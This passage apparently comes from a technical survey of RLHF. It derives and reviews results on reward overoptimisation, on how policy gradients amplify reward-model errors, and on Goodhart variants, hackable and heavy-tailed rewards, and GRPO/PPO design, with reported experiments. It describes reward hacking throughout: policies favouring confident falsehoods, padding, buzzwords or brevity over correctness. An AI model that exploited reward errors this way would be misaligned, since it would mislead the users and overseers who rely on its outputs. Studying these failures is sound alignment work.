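Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. If the reward data consist of $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the average gain is at most

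$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that chooses without information about the rewards gains nothing on average, and moving $K$ nats away from it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of $m$ independent normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so the gain cannot be much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

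Aouad and colleagues also constructed comparisons and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels. The achievable gain therefore grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. The KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons should raise it by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, then fitted $a + b\,f(M)$ to these peaks. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the shares of variance explained ($R^2$) were:

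| $f(M)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The fit for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was 0.989 for the middle proxy and 0.972 for the largest. When random noise changed a third of the labels, it fell to about 0.95 or 0.96. These results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies, but the two forms were indistinguishable for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

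In the experiment, the number of topics and gradient steps also increased with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They trained every proxy for one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed a single gradient step.

The new formula agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' 2022 best-of-n curve, which also starts out proportional to $d$ ($\sqrt{K}$ and $d$ are the same quantity). It conflicts with their PPO formula at very short distances, where that formula's infinite slope would push the reward above the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit. In the illustrative example, this happens below $d = 0.36$. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the same limit also rules out the estimate for 13 or more rounds of retraining at $d = 4.48$.

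Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit from data below 2,000 comparisons, while Aouad and colleagues fitted one smooth curve starting at 600. The proxies used by Aouad and colleagues were newer and mostly much larger, which may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this. The 2026 formula describes only how high the gold score can get. It levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, so it does not cover the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

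The rule for the KL budget also does not transfer directly to PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, but trained no policies. Their reweighted policies could move at most 9 nats, the natural logarithm of 8,192. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the final reward model had learned from about 4,000 comparisons, the natural logarithm of which is 8.3. PPO policies in that experiment still had positive gold scores beyond 200 nats.

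## 2022 to 2024: Why policy gradients amplify the errors of a reward model

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell during PPO training. Best-of-n and DPO produce curves of the same shape. All three methods make answers with high proxy scores more probable, and we can calculate the exact effect of this on the true reward for a policy with one adjustable parameter per answer.

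### Reweighting answers by their scores

For a fixed prompt, we can treat each whole answer $y$ as a single action with proxy reward $r(y)$ and true reward $v(y)$. Agarwal and colleagues show that if a softmax policy has a separate parameter for each answer, a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A(y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The advantage $A(y)$ is $r(y)$ minus the average proxy reward. This average is the same for every answer, so the rescaling cancels it, and the step is equivalent to multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescaling.

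These factors accumulate over training. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, in which the exponent is the sum of all past action values, each times its step size. For whole answers the action value is always $r(y)$, so after a total step size of $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE) the policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

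This is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, as Korbak and colleagues write it, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Stopping unpenalised training at $\lambda = 2$ therefore gives the same policy as running penalised training to convergence with $\beta = 0.5$. That may be why the penalty acted like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although PPO on a real network only roughly follows this path.

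### The covariance of true and proxy reward

The logarithm of the policy is $\log \pi_0(y) + \lambda r(y) - \log Z(\lambda)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the current average proxy reward, $\bar r$, so

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big).$$

Multiplying by $v(y)$ and summing over answers gives the rate at which the true reward changes:

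$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[v] = \sum_y \pi_\lambda(y)\, v(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(v, r).$$

The true reward rises as long as answers with above-average proxy scores tend to be better than average. Replacing the true reward $v$ with the proxy reward $r$ turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves the same identity for a process that reweights prompts instead of answers.

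The covariance depends on the current policy, so it can change sign during training. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A plain answer has proxy and true rewards of 0, and a good answer has proxy and true rewards of 1. The third answer is an exploit, perhaps a confident and well-formatted falsehood, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1. Their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001.

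| $\lambda$ | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.628 | 0.309 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 0.16 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.181 | 0.737 | 2.39 | −0.56 | −0.70 |

At the start, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.92, so the reward model would look excellent in a test. A test set of 500 answers from the initial policy would have about a 61% chance of containing no exploit. But before rescaling, the exploit's probability grows by a factor of $e^{3\lambda}$ and the good answer's by only $e^{\lambda}$, so the exploit becomes as likely as the good answer at $\lambda = 2.3$, despite starting 99 times rarer. The true reward peaks near $\lambda = 1.5$, where the covariance crosses zero.

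### The ordinary gradient

PPO and REINFORCE follow the ordinary gradient, which changes each answer's parameter in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$. The gradient of the true reward has the same form with $v$ in place of $r$. When a policy moves along one gradient, the other quantity changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the two:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[v] = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(v(y) - \bar v\,\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big),$$

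where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. This is the covariance formula with each probability squared. The exploit initially has a weight of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows the same effect for single steps with an entropy bonus, where the exponent is the step size times the advantage times the answer's current probability.

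So a rare exploit starts slowly under the ordinary gradient. The good answer's parameter initially rises about 31 times as fast as the exploit's, whereas under the natural gradient the exploit's parameter rises about three times as fast as the good answer's. With exact gradients, the good answer reaches a probability of 90% at about $t = 13$, and the exploit's probability later drops below 0.0002. The true reward stays close to 1 until the exploit takes over at about $t = 3{,}400$, then falls towards −1.

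Mei and colleagues' three-action task had the same kind of plateau. The delay was a defect in that task, but it is useful here because the answer with the highest proxy reward is the worst one. Because of the delay, someone who stopped at $t = 1{,}000$ would also have no sign that the proxy was unsafe.

A real network offers less of this protection because its answers share parameters. If the reward model overrates length, every long answer the policy samples can make longer ones more likely, including extremely long answers that it has never produced. The rate of change is still the dot product of the two gradients, but an exploit's own probability no longer determines how fast that probability grows.

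Two experiments from 2026 show this kind of reweighting in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to prompts labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on prompts labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same. The characters' names played no part in the reward. Because Barzdukas and colleagues had built the model as a mixture of two behaviours, the experiment does not establish how closely ordinary models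 fit this description.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which each reward is accurate but their sum is a bad proxy. In its three-action model, one action earns a correctness reward 91% of the time and a brevity reward 10% of the time, while another always earns the brevity reward but is correct only 10% of the time. The expected sums are 1.01 and 1.10, so the proxy slightly favours the brief action. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, the true rewards are 0.83 and 0.19. The policy starts with probabilities of 45% for the mostly correct action, 5% for the brief one and 50% for an action that earns nothing. Exact policy gradient first favours the mostly correct action, which starts out more common, and later switches to the brief one, so the true reward rises and then falls.

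In most of their runs with Qwen and Llama models, Li and colleagues found that the sum of the rewards rose while correctness collapsed. On one remainder problem, a model trained only on correctness gave the right answer in 205 tokens, while a model also rewarded for brevity gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens.

### What clipping can and cannot prevent

PPO's clip restrains the policy only relative to the previous batch, so an answer's probability can keep growing by about 20% with every batch. At that rate, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 reaches 0.5 in about 35 batches, since

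$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.2} \approx 34.1.$$

An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million needs 72 batches. Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the first figure from 35 batches to 66. For comparison, PPO's original robot experiments ran for about 490 batches.

The clip may also help by limiting the good answer and the exploit to the same 20% growth per batch, so that the exploit's higher score doesn't make it grow faster. This might be part of why Gao and colleagues saw less overoptimisation with PPO's built-in limit than with an explicit KL penalty, a difference they could not explain. But the protection ends once the good answer is too common to keep growing by 20% per batch.

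An exploit could need fewer than 35 batches, because ratios can overshoot the interval and PPO for language models usually clips each token separately. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 6.4% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 500 times more probable. An exploit's probability could therefore rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in one batch without any token reaching the clipping threshold.

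### Sampling noise and reward-model error

Much of the work on policy gradients, from baselines to advantage estimation, aims to make the gradient estimate more accurate. Write the proxy as $r(y) = v(y) + m(y)$, where $m(y)$ is the reward model's mistake on answer $y$. The gradient then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[v] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[m].$$

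With more samples, the estimate approaches this sum, including the second term. In the three-answer example, the exact proxy gradient for the exploit's parameter is initially +0.0029, while the true reward's is −0.0011, so even a perfect estimate of the proxy gradient has the wrong sign. Drawing the same answer again doesn't correct the error, because the reward model gives it the same wrong score each time.

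A baseline removes only errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt. If the reward model overrates all answers to one question by 5 points, subtracting the average score cancels the error. Differences in error between answers remain, and these affect which answers training favours.

Larger batches can make the policy learn to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. If about one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, a batch of 100 answers contains none about 90% of the time, while a batch of 10,000 contains about ten, so the larger batch pushes the policy towards the exploit more reliably. Collecting more human comparisons, by contrast, can correct the reward model itself.

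Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) draw the same distinction in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. KL limits in earlier reinforcement learning kept the policy where its advantage estimates were reliable. In RLHF, they argue, the advantages are accurate but the reward itself is wrong, so the KL penalty serves a different purpose.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting for a measure can break its link with the goal. They call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. To see which of them can make the true reward fall, split the covariance in the same way as the gradient:

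$$\mathrm{Cov}(v, r) = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v, m).$$

The variance is never negative, so the true reward falls along the natural-gradient path only when the reward model overrates worse answers enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure is the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. This kind of noise cannot bend the curve downward. The weight $e^{\lambda r}$ factors into $e^{\lambda v} e^{\lambda m}$, so goodness and error stay independent as the policy moves. $\mathrm{Cov}(v,m)$ stays at zero, and the true reward never falls. If both are normally distributed, a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward is real:

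$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(m)}.$$

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. If every score is equally noisy, though, the correction lowers the expected gain but does not change which answer looks best.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The measure may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship may itself change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The three-answer example is a case of extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer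 was always better, which then favours length far beyond the point where it helps. *Correlated Proxies* describes a simulated traffic task in which a policy exploited the proxy by making cars stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp. Human drivers almost never do this, so their driving could not reveal the proxy's error.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the decline they measured. They infer this mostly by elimination, since regressional Goodhart alone would keep the gold score rising and they thought their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart. They did not test the explanation separately.

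*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the measure without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' marks by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Similarly, padding an answer does not make it more informative, even if informative answers tend to be long. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, with the proxy gaining more than the true reward. The true reward can still fall if the change also does harm, such as wasting the reader's time.

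*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Such an agent can seek out the answers that the reward model overrates most, and so drive the true reward down. Gao and colleagues warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models capable of this.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether a proxy could be safe to optimise by any route. They call two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

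$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one expected return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The main theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

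The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The return under each reward function therefore increases fastest in one direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless that direction is the same for both reward functions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

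Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2.1. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 1 by both measures. A policy that gives the best answer 49% of the time and the worst answer 51% of the time earns 1.03 by the proxy but only 0.98 by the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second loses only 0.02 of true reward, but the proxy still counts as hackable because the definition sets no minimum size for the loss.

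Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies are restricted to a finite set and do not all behave identically, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In their example, a robot either cleans or ignores each of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms.

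The theorem does not strictly cover most language models. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of partial answer and next token, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Their definition does not depend on which policies training will reach, and it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that people should validate a trained policy before deploying it. The covariance argument is more specific because it gives the direction in which the true reward changes along one particular path.

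### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument that independent noise is harmless assumed that $Z(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ under the initial policy, is finite. For some distributions of $r$, it is infinite at every positive $\lambda$. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

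They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then some policy earns an average proxy reward as high as one likes while staying as close as one likes to the reference policy in KL divergence. To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$. These answers score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average. The divergence is roughly

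$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(r > t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm of a heavy tail grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, and take $c = 1$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the average score rises by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00003 nats. At those divergences, the average of a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by at most 0.16 and 0.007, respectively.

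If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change it, so the enormous proxy gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score. The result holds even if the error is not independent of the true reward, but it does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when training holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

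With light tails and independent errors, by contrast, they proved that if the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Without independence, an error that averages to zero at every level of true reward is not enough to guarantee this. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed and the scores are exact except for answers with true rewards between −1 and 1, which have large random errors. Selecting the highest scores then picks answers from that middle range, so the true reward stops improving.

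El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, since the true reward ends up near its starting level rather than below it.

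Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

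This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but not against ordinary overoptimisation. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss an exploit that occurs in one text in a million. A reward can also be exploitable without a heavy tail, as in the three-answer example, where no score exceeds 3.

Gao and colleagues' curves fell even though independent, light-tailed errors should have kept them rising. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors are not independent, and answers with large positive errors also tend to be bad. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails, or that a stronger search would find heavier tails in open models.

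## 2024 to 2025: Replacing the learned value function with averages over sampled answers

InstructGPT's critic was much smaller than its policy. But according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a critic is typically about as large as the policy. Training a second network of that size adds a lot to the memory and computation PPO needs.

Training an accurate critic is also difficult, because each answer receives only one score, after the last token. Predicting that score from a partial answer gets harder when the policy reasons at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that such a policy often revises what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer containing a mistake may still lead to a correct result thousands of tokens later.

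A program can also estimate a prompt's value without a critic by sampling several answers and averaging their scores. This requires generating more text but doesn't need a second network.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out average

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that training language models does not require most of PPO's components. PPO's designers had to control very noisy gradients from policies that started out random. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy.

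They therefore treated each answer as a single action and used REINFORCE, with a baseline that Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. For $k$ answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j).$$

The average leaves out the answer's own score, so it does not depend on that answer and adds no bias to the gradient. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

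Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, two open models, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers from the datasets. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's answer, in percent:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
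| Leave-one-out, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Per-token policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The per-token policy gradient has no clipping and uses $\lambda = 1$ in its advantage estimates, but it keeps a critic as its baseline. It achieves most of REINFORCE's improvement over PPO, so the critic was not the main reason that PPO did worse, though removing it did not hurt performance. In separate runs of PPO, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0, which suggests that the harm from the critic's bias outweighed the benefit of less noise. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

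PPO's 32% with Llama may reflect a poor run more than a general weakness. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four answers. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test for overoptimisation, so their results do not show whether the simpler method is safer against a faulty reward model.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike Ahmadian and colleagues, they kept PPO's clipped objective and replaced only the critic. For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

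$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. With $\rho_{i,t}$ the probability ratio of token $t$ in answer $i$, each token contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta \hat D_{i,t},$$

where $\hat D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. The objective adds up these terms within each answer, divides the sum by the answer's length in tokens, $|y_i|$, and then averages the results over the group. PPO for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO subtracts it from the objective, so the penalty does not affect the advantages. DeepSeek suggests that PPO's version may discourage long answers, because the penalty adds up over tokens.

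The first GRPO experiment used a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers for each mathematics question. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They made only one update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose again that four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by four, not three), so the advantages are

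$$\frac{0.75}{0.433} \approx 1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \ \text{(three times)}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, which gives the same advantages as in the previous example. The gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the reward model, yet it changes the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With the leave-one-out average, the first answer's advantage would be 0.02 here, compared with 1 in the previous example.

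Rule-based rewards largely avoid this problem because equally good answers usually get identical scores. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL penalty. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, so even a group of equally good answers produces full-sized advantages. But rule-based rewards make training on hard questions inefficient. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer.

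Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a related failure with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. The good answer's advantage is negative because the mean is subtracted, and the leave-one-out average would make it negative too, although Pan and colleagues blame GRPO's standardisation. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences and shrinks large ones. It therefore limits the damage from extreme scores, since no advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for four answers. As a remedy, Pan and colleagues propose a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

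### Length and difficulty biases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in GRPO, one from dividing by each answer's length and the other from dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. GRPO divides the advantage by the answer's length, so each token has a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. It therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, tokens in shorter ones get a larger boost, so the policy learns to write short correct answers and long wrong ones.

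The standard deviation affects how much each question counts. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and correct answers score 1, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Ignoring length, the question's contribution to the gradient is then

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO still pushes $p$ upwards on every question, but it no longer maximises average accuracy. Questions that the policy solves 2% or 98% of the time each get 3.6 times as much weight as one it solves half the time. This is a bias relative to average accuracy, though someone who cares more about very hard questions might want the extra weight on those.

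Liu and colleagues' correction, *Dr. GRPO* (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the score minus the group's mean, and the program divides the sum over tokens by a constant instead of the answer's length. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of the leave-one-out values. For a group of $G$ answers, the factor is $(G-1)/G$, so including an answer's own score in the average shrinks the gradient slightly but does not change its direction.

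Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer at first with both, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. On test problems, the two had similar accuracy overall, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, which divide by answer length as GRPO does, although PPO's objective does not call for it.

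### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek used GRPO on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. It started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The reward had two parts with equal weight, both computed by rules:

- The *accuracy reward* depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests.
- The *format reward* checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags.

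DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, which DeepSeek describes as the model learning to spend more time thinking. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length bias may account for part of this growth. They also found that the pretrained model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" while checking its work, so the behaviour did not originate with reinforcement learning.

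DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

But rules cannot determine whether an essay is helpful or a reply is safe, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

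DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The learned rewards still seem to have helped. During the final stage, scores on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, rose by 25% and 17%, while mathematics and coding scores barely improved. GPT-4 Turbo judged both helpfulness tests, so these gains are not direct evidence of what people prefer.

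### The case for keeping a critic

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a correct solution contains a useless detour, GRPO reinforces the detour too. A good critic could give the detour a lower advantage than the useful steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did much worse than GRPO on MATH with the usual $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as well with $\lambda = 1$, which suggests that poor settings explain some of PPO's bad results. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needs less memory and less tuning.

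Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to two problems with the critic. The first is that the critic is commonly initialised as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished answers and so gives lower scores to less complete ones. The critic's values therefore rise as an answer progresses, and each step looks like an improvement. These false gains add up, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages. Yuan and colleagues found that answers became much shorter as a result, and accuracy fell. The second problem is that with $\lambda = 0.95$ the final score has almost no effect on the critic's targets for early tokens, so the critic learns mostly from its own inaccurate predictions.

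The repaired version of PPO first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy, then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. On recent AIME problems, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, standard PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. With longer answers allowed, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, but the two were nearly equal on tests of science and programming.

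The policy did best with $\lambda = 0.99$, while $\lambda = 1$ lowered its score to 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues had found $\lambda = 1$ best on much shorter answers. The results may differ because longer answers produce noisier estimates and a well-trained critic introduces less bias.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

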